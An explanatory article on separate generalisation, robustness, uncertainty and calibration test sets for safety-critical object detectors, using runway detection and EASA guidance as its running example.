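# Separate test sets for generalisation, robustness and uncertainty in safety-critical object detection

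## What a detector outputs, how it is scored and where its uncertainty comes from

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class (such as "car" or "runway") and a confidence score. Detectors find pedestrians for driver-assistance systems, obstacles on railway tracks, mines in survey images, and runways for camera-assisted aircraft landing. Missing an object in these uses can be fatal, and a good average score on ordinary test images is not enough to show that a detector is fit for use. It may fail in fog or at an airport missing from its training images, and it may give a wrong box the same high confidence as a correct one. Developers therefore hold out more than one test set: a generalisation set for new places and image sources, a robustness set for degraded or rare conditions, and an uncertainty set for checking whether the detector's stated uncertainty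 corresponds to its errors.

### From an image to a list of boxes

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage landing system that uses a camera on an aircraft approaching an airport. A detector first draws a box around the runway. The second stage crops the image to that box and locates the runway's four corners, and the third computes the aircraft's position and tilt from the corners. If the box cuts off a corner, the later stages lose information they need.

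A detector describes each box with five numbers: the horizontal and vertical position of its centre, its width, its height, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A detector with several classes also adds a class label, but a runway detector needs only one class. The score mainly indicates how likely it is that an object is there, but *Uncertainty Estimation for Single Stage Object Detection* (Mielke, 2025) explains that in many current detectors it also reflects how well the box is expected to fit. The system then discards every box whose score is below a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. A lower threshold keeps more real runways, but also more taxiways and roads that the detector has mistaken for runways.

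Most detectors first produce several boxes around the same object, so a clean-up step removes the duplicates. The usual method, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most detectors built on convolutional networks still work this way, while newer designs learn to output one box per object and skip the step. At large airports, the step may delete a correct box, because two parallel runways seen from far away can have heavily overlapping boxes.

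Intersection over Union (IoU) measures the overlap of two boxes as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not touch have an IoU of 0. The same position error lowers IoU more for small objects, such as a runway seen at the start of an approach. Shifting a box 200 pixels wide sideways by 5 pixels gives an IoU of 0.95 with the original, but the same shift gives only 0.6 for a box 20 pixels wide. *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024) reports this problem with small targets in radar images, where boxes that looked right fell short of the usual IoU threshold of 0.5.

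### Matching, precision, recall and mAP

An evaluator scores a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people (or a simulator) have drawn around the real objects. The survey *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018) sets out the standard procedure, which goes through the predictions of each class one by one. Evaluators normally start with the most confident prediction. A prediction counts as a true positive if its IoU with a labelled object of the same class reaches the threshold and no earlier prediction has taken that object. Otherwise it is a false positive. Labelled objects still unpaired at the end are misses, or false negatives.

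Suppose an image shows three labelled runways, A, B and C, and the detector returns four boxes. With an IoU threshold of 0.5, matching works as follows.

| Box | Confidence | Best overlap (IoU) | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.88 with runway A | true positive | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.05 (it lies on a taxiway) | false positive | 1/2 | 1/3 |
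| 3 | 0.70 | 0.62 with runway B | true positive | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.52 with runway A, already paired | false positive | 2/4 | 2/3 |

Box 4 covers about half of runway A. It overlapped box 1 too little for the clean-up step to delete it, and it counts as a false positive (FP) because box 1 is already matched to that runway. The detector missed runway C, which counts as a false negative (FN). Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, TP / (TP + FP), here 2 out of 4. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found, TP / (TP + FN), here 2 out of 3.

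Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold. A threshold of 0.9 would keep only box 1, giving a precision of 1 and a recall of one third. Average precision (AP) removes this dependence by taking the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold falls. The precision at each level of recall is usually taken as the best one reached at that recall or higher. In the example, it is 1 up to a recall of one third, 2/3 up to a recall of two thirds, and 0 beyond that, because the detector misses runway C at every threshold. AP is therefore 1/3 + 2/9, or about 0.56.

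Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. Many evaluators also average over IoU thresholds. COCO, a widely used benchmark of everyday photographs with 80 classes, uses ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, as *The Big Data Myth* (2023) describes. As the threshold rises, box 3 stops counting as correct at 0.65 and box 1 at 0.90, so the average for the same four boxes drops to 0.33.

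An mAP figure therefore means little without its IoU threshold. Bougacha and colleagues tested one runway detector that scored 0.97 at an IoU of 0.5, 0.81 at 0.75, and 0.70 averaged over the ten thresholds. It found nearly all the runways but placed many boxes loosely, which matters a lot for a second stage that needs the corners. Authors often multiply mAP by 100. On that scale, the five sizes of YOLO26, a current family of real-time detectors, score between 40.9 and 57.5 on COCO.

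mAP also ignores most of what a detector reports about its own reliability. It uses confidence only to rank the boxes, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. Some detectors output a margin of error for each box edge, and mAP takes no account of that at all. Feng, Harakeh and colleagues (2020), in *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, point out that two detectors with the same boxes and wildly different margins get the same mAP.

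### The operational design domain and distribution shift

A score holds only for the images it was computed on, so the developers of a safety-critical system have to write down where and when they intend it to work. This statement is called the operational design domain (ODD). In the ODD that Bougacha and colleagues give for the runway detector, the aircraft is between 6,000 and 280 metres from the landing threshold, within 3 degrees of the runway's axis on either side, and on a descent path between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees. It may roll by up to 30 degrees at the far end of the approach but only 10 near the runway. The runway has painted stripes marking its threshold, and the weather is good. This ODD therefore excludes approaches in fog and small airfields without the stripes.

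The training images never cover the whole ODD, because they come from certain airports, certain cameras or simulators, and certain times of day. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. It can occur inside the ODD as well as outside it. For example, an airport missing from the training data is inside the ODD in clear weather, but may look unlike anything in the training images.

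It is hard to predict how much a shift in the data will lower a detector's score. Feng and colleagues trained a detector on a large collection of driving videos and tested it, for cars and people only, on new images from that collection and on two other driving datasets. Its mAP was 40.6 on the new images and 37.1 and 5.3 on the other two datasets. All three test sets show ordinary traffic, and the 5.3 could not have been predicted from the 40.6. The detector is now old, but testing on other datasets as well is still the right method.

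Bad weather is a different sort of shift. In *GroupEnsemble*, Yang, Popović and colleagues (2026) tested a more recent detector on German street scenes and then on the same scenes with simulated fog that cut visibility to 150 metres. The mAP fell from 37.8 to 26.1. Because the scenes were otherwise identical, the fog alone caused the drop. The driving comparison cannot isolate a cause because place, camera and labelling habits all changed together.

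### Uncertainty in the image and uncertainty in the model

A detector can be unsure for two reasons. The first, called aleatoric uncertainty, is that the image lacks the necessary information. Cloud may hide the far end of the runway, or the runway may be only a few blurred pixels, and further training can't supply the missing detail. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the training data. For example, the image may be sharp but show a runway surface that the training data never included. More training data of the right kind reduces this uncertainty.

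The two kinds of uncertainty need different remedies. A better sensor or flying closer can reduce the first. The second is a reason to collect more images or narrow the ODD and, during flight, to hand control back to the pilot.

### How a detector produces an estimate

The uncertainty estimate that needs the least extra computation is the confidence score, which every detector already outputs. Ordinary training does not guarantee that this score is calibrated, so boxes scored 0.9 may not be right nine times in ten. Yang and colleagues also stress that the score mostly concerns the class and whether the object exists. A detector can correctly give a runway a high score and still place the runway's left edge thirty pixels out.

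A second way to estimate uncertainty is to add an output that predicts a variance for each box edge, which indicates how far off the edge is likely to be. The model learns this without uncertainty labels by minimising (y − μ)² / 2σ² + ½ log σ² during training, where y is the true position of the edge, μ the predicted position and σ² the predicted variance. A larger σ² reduces the penalty for an error in the first term but increases the second term. For an error of 6 pixels the total is lowest when σ is also 6, so the model learns to predict large variances for the kinds of image on which it tends to make large errors. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) cites evidence that this variance rises with occlusion, distance and poor image quality. For cameras, however, Feng and colleagues found that after they allowed for box size, the variance had a correlation of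 0.49 with occlusion and only 0.09 with distance. The method needs a single pass through the network and mainly captures uncertainty in the image.

Dropout can be used to estimate the model's uncertainty instead. During training, it switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, commonly to reduce overfitting. If the developer leaves it on afterwards and runs the same image through ten times, ten slightly different networks give ten sets of boxes. A program groups the boxes that overlap strongly and share a class, averages each group into one box, and uses the spread within the group as the uncertainty. Yang and colleagues also scale down the confidence when some passes miss the object, so an object detected in three of five passes keeps 60 percent of its highest score. The result depends on where in the network the dropout is. Mielke tried three places in a YOLOv8 detector,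 and only fairly heavy dropout in the last part, the detection head, gave a spread comparable to that of separately trained networks.

Those separately trained networks form an ensemble. The developer trains, say, five detectors from different random starting points and groups their boxes in the same way. The five tend to agree on familiar kinds of image and should disagree more on unfamiliar ones. This method requires five rounds of training and much more computation to run.

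The last method runs the unmodified detector on several altered copies of the image, for instance recoloured ones, and measures how much the output varies. Sahu, Sural and colleagues (2025), in *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles*, recoloured only the detected objects. The variance of the confidence score was about four times as high for false positives as for true positives, and the variance of box height eleven times as high. They removed 32 percent of the false positives and kept 95 percent of the true positives by discarding the most unstable boxes. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), which concerns models that label every pixel, found that altered copies can reveal uncertainty about thin structures and boundaries where dropout shows only moderate uncertainty. A distant runway is also a thin structure,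 but the finding may not carry over to runway detection.

Repeated passes are slow. On the hardware that Feng and colleagues used, a plain detector processed 22 images a second. Predicting variances reduced this to 15, and adding ten dropout passes reduced it to fewer than 3. Sahu and colleagues' method processed about 5 images a second with a large model on a newer chip. Running the passes in parallel saves time. Yang and colleagues sent five dropout copies through the final part of the network in parallel, which took 1.7 times as long as a single pass through that part. An ensemble of five run one after another took 5 times as long.

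Studies disagree on whether the extra passes are worthwhile. Yang and colleagues report 9.4 for the plain detector, 18.9 with dropout and 19.3 with an ensemble, on a score that combines detection quality with the quality of the stated uncertainty. Feng and colleagues, using the same score on other data, got 33.3 from predicted variances alone, 32.3 after adding dropout and 33.2 with an ensemble, and concluded that the passes did not justify the extra computation. Much of the disagreement comes from the baselines. Yang and colleagues' plain detector gave no estimate of uncertainty in box position, so adding any estimate was bound to help, whereas Feng and colleagues' baseline already had one. Feng and colleagues also trained on about 70,000 images, and epistemic uncertainty shrinks as data grow, so a developer with a few thousand real landing images has less reason to expect the same result.

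### Adding the two kinds together

When predicted variances are combined with repeated passes, the total variance of a box edge is the average of the predicted variances plus the variance of the predicted positions. Suppose five networks place the left edge of a runway at pixels 398, 399, 400, 401 and 402, and each predicts a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The average predicted variance, which is the image part, is 9, and the variance of the positions, which is the model part, is 2. The total is 11, a standard deviation of about 3.3 pixels.

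The two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate in practice than the arithmetic suggests. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, describes an ensemble of image classifiers in which the two estimates were almost perfectly correlated, so in practice they measured the same thing. It also reports that estimates of image uncertainty were about as good at picking out unfamiliar inputs as estimates of model uncertainty, which should be better at this. *Position* (2026), a separate paper, notes growing doubt in recent studies about whether the two-way split is complete or even coherent. The distinction is still useful for thinking about causes and remedies, but a developer who relies on the "epistemic" number to flag unknown objects has to test that it does so.

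A more basic problem, specific to detection, is that all five methods attach their estimate to a box, so a runway that the detector missed gets no estimate. When Mielke added increasing amounts of noise to COCO images, the average number of detections per image fell from 4.88 to 0.08. The ensemble's spread in box position rose at first, then fell at the heaviest noise levels because only the largest and easiest objects were still detected. Low uncertainty on the remaining boxes therefore does not show that the detector has found the runway.

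Someone who has to approve the runway detector therefore needs to know whether it works at airports and on image sources that were not in its training data, whether it still works in fog, in glare and at the edge of its ODD, and whether its stated uncertainty is higher when it is wrong.

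## Why the test sets are kept apart from training and from each other

Developers keep test images out of development because a detector's score on images used to build it does not predict how it will do on new ones. They also divide the test images into separate sets, because a single score over ordinary and difficult images mostly reflects whichever kind is more numerous. If most of the images show clear days, for example, the average can hide failures in fog.

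### How repeated tuning spoils a test set

Before the final test, developers use labelled training images to set the network's weights and labelled validation images to choose between versions that differ in, for example, network size or confidence threshold. The network isn't trained on the validation images, but the developer keeps the version that scores best on them, and some of that version's lead is luck.

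Suppose a developer tests twenty versions of a runway detector on the same 500 runways, and each version would find 90 percent of runways in the long run. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If the versions made their errors independently, the best of the twenty would score about 92.5 percent on average, although it is no better than the others. Versions of one detector tend to miss the same runways, so the real overestimate is smaller. It grows with the number of versions tried and shrinks as the test set gets larger.

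A test set is compromised in the same way when a developer tests, changes something because of the result, and tests again. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) warns in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024) that going back to change the data or the training after a test may invalidate the test set, in which case the developer needs a new one. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, is slightly less strict. It excludes the test set from the cycle of training and validation, but accepts that a developer may evaluate several models on it under careful control.

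Engineers can also tune a detector to the test set without training on its images. If an engineer looks through the runways the detector missed, notices snow on many of them and adds other snowy runways to the training data, the detector may improve, but its new score on the same test images will probably overstate the improvement.

Developers can easily fit a model to a test set by accident if they can open it, so separation depends partly on who holds the data. RAIL-BENCH, a benchmark for railway scenes, withholds its test labels so that developers cannot score their own models on the test images. Guidance from the University of York on assuring machine learning in autonomous systems requires that verification data not overlap with development data. In June 2026, the German standards institute published DIN SPEC 92007 (DIN, 2026), which sets general requirements for test data sets. It has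 clauses on separating test data from the development of the AI system, on confidentiality and on protection against tampering.

### EASA's requirements for test data

EASA asks developers to divide their data into training, validation and test sets (objective DM-06 of the concept paper). The generalisation, robustness and uncertainty sets would all be test data. Objective DM-07 covers checks on the data, including its independence. For safety-related applications, the developer should allocate the test data independently of the training and validation data, with no data point in common, and the requirements should be stricter for more critical applications.

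The test data should ideally be real, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for instance to cover conditions at or beyond the aircraft's safe flight limits. Real data is preferable because images from one simulator share the same textures and lighting, and a detector that has learned to rely on them can score well on more images from that simulator but badly on photographs.

Having no data point in common is a weak condition for images, however. Two frames filmed a twenty-fifth of a second apart are different data points, but they show the same runway from nearly the same position. A developer who puts alternate frames of a video into the training and test sets meets the condition but learns very little from the test. Such mistakes happen in practice. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025) list data leakage among the common problems they found when auditing AI systems, in *Safe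 and Certifiable AI Systems*, a white paper from the certification company TÜV AUSTRIA and its research partners. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of a research project for EASA, also counts inappropriate data splits among the common pitfalls. A developer therefore has to, at least, keep all frames from a recording in the same set. To test how well the detector works in new places, the developer also has to keep all recordings from a location in the same set.

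The concept paper is guidance for applicants until formal rules exist, and those rules are still in draft. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, and the EASA consultation list gives 10 March 2026 as the deadline for comments. The proposal keeps the principle of separate data. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that organisations will have to keep their data sets independent and show that the training, validation and test data represent the conditions of use. A second proposal is meant to connect these general requirements to the existing rules for each area of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned it for 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that, on 10 September 2026, EASA had not yet published the second proposal or responded to the comments on the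 first.

The industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is also late. EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, is developing it with the engineering association SAE International. In August 2025 they were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Developers who want approval for a runway detector today therefore work mainly from the concept paper, which EASA (2026) has also been revising. A proposed third issue would extend the paper to other AI techniques and to more automated systems, and comments on it closed in August 2026.

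### The generalisation gap

Objective LM-04 of the concept paper asks developers for a numerical limit on how much worse a model may do in operation than in development. EASA defines the generalisation gap of a model f as

G = | E_out − E_in |

where E_in is the model's error on its training data and E_out is its expected error in operation. Nobody can measure E_out directly, so a bound on the gap is a statement about probability: P(G < ε) > 1 − δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, for example, the gap would stay below 5 percentage points for at least 95 percent of the training sets that one could draw from the same source.

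One family of bounds depends on how complex the model is. The usual measure is the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs to which models of that type can assign two labels in every possible combination. A model that can fit any labelling of its training data may have memorised them, so a low training error is weak evidence that it will do well elsewhere. For N training examples, the concept paper gives the bound

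G < √( ( d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ) ) / N )

This bound is useless for large networks. The VC dimension of a neural network grows at least in proportion to the number of its weights, and even small detectors have millions of them. If d is one million, which is a low estimate, and the developer has a million training images, the formula gives 0.83 with δ = 0.05. This guarantees only that an error rate of 2 percent in training will stay below 85 percent in operation. Reducing the bound to 0.05 would take about 3.5 billion images. EASA concludes that the bounds for large models are often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data, though it allows developers to use tighter ones if they appear.

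The MLEAP Consortium reviewed the available methods and noted that some other theoretical measures, based on norms that depend on the size of the network's weights, correlate negatively with generalisation. A developer who used such a measure to choose between two detectors could pick the one that generalises worse.

For now, EASA accepts a bound derived from the test set instead. If the developer fixed the detector before the test and the test images are a random sample of operational images, the error on them is an unbiased estimate of E_out, however complex the network is. This approach requires a large test set in addition to the training data.

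All these bounds assume that the training data and the operational data come from the same source. They limit how much performance can drop because the detector memorised its training images, but they don't cover distribution shift. A detector trained on images of 20 airports could have a tiny generalisation gap on new images of those airports and still fail at a different one.

### Why one pooled score is not enough

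Suppose a test set contains 9,500 objects in ordinary conditions and 500 in fog. The detector finds 98 percent of the ordinary objects and 60 percent of those in fog. In total it finds 9,310 + 300 = 9,610 of the 10,000 objects, a recall of 96.1 percent. That is less than two points below the recall in ordinary conditions, and a reader could not tell from it that the detector misses 40 percent of the objects in fog. Those objects make up only 5 percent of the test set but account for more than half of the misses, 200 out of 390.

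A pooled score can also lead a developer to choose the wrong detector. If a second detector finds 99 percent of the ordinary objects but only 42 percent of those in fog, its pooled recall is 0.9615, slightly higher than the first detector's. A developer who looked only at pooled recall would pick the second detector, even though it misses 58 percent of the objects in fog.

The pooled score also depends on the proportion of foggy objects, which the developer chose. With equal numbers of ordinary and foggy objects, the first detector's recall would be 0.79 instead of 0.961. Either figure is the recall to expect in operation only if the test set has the same mixture as operation. If 1 object in 200 appears in fog in operation, the expected recall is 0.995 × 0.98 + 0.005 × 0.60, or about 0.978.

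That calculation requires the developer to know how common fog is and to have foggy test images that are typical of the fog in which the detector will operate. A robustness set usually provides neither. Developers normally choose its images because they are difficult, or create them by adding simulated fog to clear images. The 0.60 therefore measures performance only on those images. It helps developers find weaknesses and compare detectors, but it doesn't estimate the failure rate in real fog or across all flights.

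EASA makes a similar distinction. It wants the data sets to be representative, meaning sampled independently and from the right distribution. For robustness (objective LM-13), it asks for test cases that include difficult conditions inside the ODD, such as snow and fog. It adds two further sets of cases, one of out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything the model was trained to handle, and one of adversarial inputs, which are designed to cause errors. A representative sample would contain few of these cases, and adding many would make it unrepresentative. EASA (2026) also suggests that aviation authorities ask applicants whether their evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions.

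The uncertainty set must include enough images that the detector gets wrong for a developer to check whether uncertainty is higher on errors, and a good detector makes few errors on ordinary images. The set also includes unknown objects, for which the detector has no correct class to give. Counting them as misses would lower recall for a reason unrelated to finding runways.

Separate test sets also stay usable for longer. Once a developer has studied the detector's failures in fog and retrained it to correct them, those fog images can no longer serve as a final test, but an untouched generalisation set still can. EASA suggests adding adversarial inputs to the training data to make a model more robust, after which the developer needs new adversarial inputs for testing. This advantage disappears if the sets share scenes. A developer who adds simulated fog to the images of the generalisation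 set, for example, has to retire both versions of a scene together.

### A further set for calibration

Many detectors need adjusting after training so that their confidence scores, or the margins around their boxes, reflect how often the detectors are right. This requires labelled images that are in neither the training set nor the test sets.

Suppose the developer wants to add a margin to each edge of a runway box so that the true edge lies within it 90 percent of the time. The developer can choose a margin that covers 90 percent of the detector's past errors. If those errors come from training images, for which the detector has already learned the right answers, 4 pixels may be enough. On new images, the same margin may cover only 70 percent of the edges, so it would be too narrow in flight.

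Taking the margin from test images makes the test impossible to fail. If the developer finds that 7 pixels cover 90 percent of the edges in the test set and then reports coverage on the same set, the result will be 90 percent however good or bad the detector is. The same applies to rescaling confidence scores or choosing the confidence threshold using test images.

A separate calibration set is safer than reusing the validation set. The network did not train on the validation images, but the developer chose the final version partly because it did well on them, so its errors there tend to be a little smaller than on new images. This bias may be slight if the set is large and the developer compared only a few versions, but confirming that requires fresh images. The developer uses the calibration set after the detector is final and before opening any test set. EASA divides data into training,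 validation and test sets and does not provide separately for calibration, so the calibration images have to come out of the development data.

Conformal prediction uses a calibration set to choose margins with a stated coverage, and its guarantee depends on this separation. The guarantee also requires calibration images that resemble those in operation, so margins calibrated in clear weather may not hold in fog.

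### How many images a test needs

The simplest case is a test with no misses. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is just under 5 percent for p = 0.001 and n = 3,000. A developer who sees no misses in 3,000 trials can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below about 0.1 percent. In general, the bound is roughly 3/n, so showing a miss rate below one in a million would take three million trials without a miss. A single miss in 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 0.16 percent.

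Most tests do produce misses, and the developer then wants to estimate a rate to within some margin ε. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that is sufficient whatever the true rate is:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 0.01 and 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05), this comes to about 18,400 samples. Halving the margin requires four times as many.

This figure is conservative because it assumes the worst case. If recall is near 0.98, about 750 objects are enough for a margin of 0.01 under the normal approximation. A smaller set can also be enough when the developer is looking for a large effect. With 500 objects in fog and a recall of 0.60, the margin is about 0.04. That is too wide to certify a rate, but recall is clearly far below 0.98.

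The same formula gives the sample size needed to test several models. If the developer fixes 100 candidates before seeing any results and wants the margin of 0.01 to hold for all of them, the developer must divide δ by 100, which raises the sample size from 18,400 to about 41,500. This moderate increase supports the view of Cima and colleagues that controlled reuse can be acceptable. The calculation doesn't cover a developer who uses each result to design the next candidate, because the later models then depend on the test data.

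All these formulas require independent samples, and this is the hardest requirement to meet with image data. Suppose the 3,000 trials are frames from 30 filmed approaches, with 100 frames each. If the detector finds the runway in one frame, it will probably find it in the next. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters by dividing the number of samples by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames in each video and ρ is the correlation between the results for two frames of the same video. With ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 frames are equivalent to about 59 independent ones, and a test without misses gives an upper bound on the miss rate of about 5 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

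Developers also cannot estimate ρ from a test without misses, so the cautious choice is to count approaches. But 30 approaches without a miss show only that the detector misses the runway at some point in fewer than about 10 percent of approaches. For a claim about new airports, the developer should count airports, and few datasets have enough airports for a tight bound.

The formulas apply to rates, such as the share of runways found, but not directly to mAP, which depends on the ranking of all the boxes together. A developer can still estimate the margin for mAP by repeatedly drawing whole recordings at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and checking how much mAP varies from draw to draw.

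### One large set or several

Splitting test data makes each test less precise. Suppose a developer can afford 12,000 independent labelled images. If all of them form one test set, the margin of error is about 0.012 by Hoeffding's inequality, and if the detector misses nothing, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 0.025 percent. If they are divided into three test sets and a calibration set of 3,000 images each, the margin for each test set rises to 0.025 and the bound to 0.1 percent. This loss matters because labelling is expensive and real landing images are scarce.

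The alternative is one large set with detailed metadata, such as the airport, weather, distance and time of day for every image. The developer can then compute recall separately for fog, for night and for each airport, which would expose the failure in the pooling example without dividing the data. The developer can also study combinations, such as fog at an unfamiliar airport, that separately built sets may leave out. An image can belong to several of these subsets.

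Slicing works only for conditions that appear often enough in the test set. If fog affects 1 image in 200, a random sample of 10,000 images contains about 50 in fog. A recall of 0.60 on those would have a margin of error of about 0.14 either way, and getting 500 foggy images by random sampling would take 100,000 images. Testing combinations of conditions requires even more data. EASA suggests checking whether a data set is complete by dividing the ODD into cells according to its operating parameters and counting the data points in each. Five parameters with four bands each make 1,024 cells, so 10,000 images spread evenly would put only about ten in each cell.

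Choosing slices after the test can also mislead a developer. At 95 percent confidence, about five in every hundred intervals will miss the true value by chance, so a developer who examines a hundred slices will probably find some that look alarming or reassuring for no reason. Naming the important slices in advance reduces this problem but doesn't help with reuse. A developer who studies the fog slice and then retrains the detector has tuned it against part of the only test set.

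It is probably better to combine separate test sets with slicing. The developer keeps one archive with full metadata, assigns each recording to training, validation, calibration or a particular test set before development starts, and collects extra images of rare conditions. The developer can then still use the metadata to slice each set.

Schweighofer and colleagues propose a certification scheme that requires a precise statistical definition of the domain in which the system will work, minimum performance requirements that depend on the risk, and a statistical test of those requirements on independent samples from that domain. If the samples are random, the sample-size formulas apply and the test estimates the failure rate in operation, which a collection of difficult images cannot do. The scheme also assesses robustness, but its main claim depends on the random sample.

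This method is strong when a developer can draw random samples from the actual process, as in sorting parts on a production line. It is harder to apply to landing aircraft, because nobody has a random sample of all future approaches, and a sample of practical size would include very few examples of the rare conditions that worry pilots most. The developer could treat fog as a separate domain with its own minimum recall and random sample, but that amounts to building a separate test set. The result would also hold only for the domain the developer defined, so a random sample of approaches to the airports now in use would be weak evidence about an airport added later.

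## The generalisation set: new places and new image sources

A generalisation set contains images from inside the ODD that differ from the training images in a planned way, usually in the place they show or the source they come from. A runway detector that works at the 20 airports in its training images may rely on details of those airports, such as a nearby motorway or a particular shade of concrete, rather than on what runways look like in general. Testing it at other airports shows whether it does.

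### Choosing what has to be new

The developer first identifies what will change once the detector is in use. This is the airport for a landing system that airlines will use at new destinations, and the camera for a detector on trains that stay on one line but get new cameras. The developer then puts all the images from any one airport or camera on the same side of the split.

The unit used to split the data has to be large enough that recognisable scenery doesn't appear in both the training and test sets. Splitting by runway doesn't achieve this, because two parallel runways appear in the same images and the two ends of one runway share their surroundings. If several simulators reproduce the same airport, all versions of it have to go in the same set.

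Place and image source can change separately or together. The first version of the runway dataset in *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2025) separates them. Its 14,433 training images come from Google Earth and show 32 runways at 16 airports. The test set has 2,221 Google Earth images of 40 airports absent from the training set, so only the place changes. It also has 103 real frames from landing videos, divided into nominal cases, edge cases and a group for domain adaptation (adjusting a detector to a new image source). The domain adaptation group shows five runways from the training set, so only the source changes. The edge cases belong in a robustness set. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) later used LARD images in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* to compute box margins with guaranteed coverage.

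Ducoffe and colleagues chose about 450 training images per runway as a compromise, because thousands would include many near-duplicates and a few dozen would rarely include the extreme positions of an approach. The test set has only about 28 synthetic images per runway but covers more than twice as many airports as the training set, which makes it more informative about performance at new places.

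### Leakage between neighbouring images

Data leakage, where test images duplicate or closely resemble training images, is common. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found images shared between the training and test splits of every dataset it analysed. Leakage usually raises scores, though it can lower them if the two copies of an image have different labels.

In *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on a driving dataset from Volvo Cars. They trained a detector on five video sequences and tested it on the 1,790 images in two others. They then copied a growing share of the test images into the training set, removing the same number of training images each time, and repeated every step ten times with different random choices.

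| Share of test images copied into training | mAP |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.486 |
| 10% | 0.595 |
| 20% | 0.701 |
| 50% | 0.760 |
| 100% | 0.835 |

The first 10 percent, 179 images, produced almost a third of the total rise. If the detector had improved only on the copied images, the rise would have been closer to a tenth of the total. It probably also improved on the other frames from the same two drives, which show the same streets and often the same cars.

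Developers can search for leaked images with a perceptual hash, a short string of bits that changes little when an image is resized or slightly recoloured. Two images usually count as similar if their hashes differ by 10 bits or fewer. After splitting by sequence, Babu and colleagues found only a handful of close pairs, the closest differing by 4 bits. Their full method, which also uses the rise in scores as more images leak, detected previously unknown leakage in KITTI, a widely used driving benchmark.

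A hash check can catch mistakes, but it can't replace a split by place. Two photographs of the same runway, one from 5 kilometres in the morning and one from 500 metres in the afternoon, may have very different hashes. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the training and test drives in the nuScenes and Argoverse 2 datasets return to the same locations. When researchers re-split the datasets by geography, methods for drawing road maps from sensor data scored much lower. The researchers also found that some earlier conclusions about which designs work best may have been misleading.

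### Keeping the other conditions the same

A lower score at new airports shows a failure to generalise only if the new images are otherwise about as difficult as the old ones. Suppose a detector finds 99 percent of nearby runways and 90 percent of distant ones at every airport. If half the runways in the images of familiar airports are distant, its recall is 94.5 percent. If 80 percent of the runways in the images of new airports are distant, its recall falls to 91.8 percent, although it detects runways at the same distance equally well in both sets.

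The developer therefore keeps the new images inside the ODD and matches the mix of distances, angles and lighting. It also helps to hold out some recordings from the training airports as a comparison set. The difference between the two test scores is an estimate of how much the new places reduce performance. This difference is not the formal generalisation gap, which assumes that all the data come from one source.

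### How LARD 2.0 is built

Bougacha and colleagues took the world's 300 busiest airports and removed those with poor satellite imagery, which left 260 airports with about 980 runways. For each runway they drew ten random aircraft positions in each of three distance bands, using the ranges in the ODD. Training and test airports therefore have nearly the same mix of distances and angles. The draws are uniform, whereas real approaches cluster around the ideal path, so a score on these images does not estimate performance over real flights.

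Five generators then rendered the same positions: three virtual globes based on satellite images (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Flight Simulator). Each would have produced roughly 30,000 images, but Bougacha and colleagues discarded many faulty ones, such as views from inside a hillside or runways with missing markings. About 110,000 images remain in total, from 18,000 for Bing Maps to 26,000 for Flight Simulator.

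The generators place the same runway in slightly different positions, and an error of a few metres at a corner would make a label useless. Bougacha and colleagues therefore built a table of corner coordinates for each generator. They rendered each runway end from directly above in every generator and located its corners with a separate detector trained on 500 hand-labelled images.

LARD 2.0 assigns half the airports to training and half to testing. The same split applies to all five generators, so a detector never trains on a Bing Maps view of an airport that appears in the X-Plane test images. LARD 2.0 has no matching test set from the training airports, so it measures how well a detector does at new airports but not how much worse it does there than at the training airports.

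### Training on one image source or several

Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven detectors with the same architecture and settings. They trained five on images from a single generator, five on images from all generators except one, and one on images from all five. Testing each detector on images from each generator separates the effect of new airports from the effect of a new image source. For a detector trained only on X-Plane images, only the airports are new in the X-Plane test images, but both the airports and the source are new in the Bing Maps test images.

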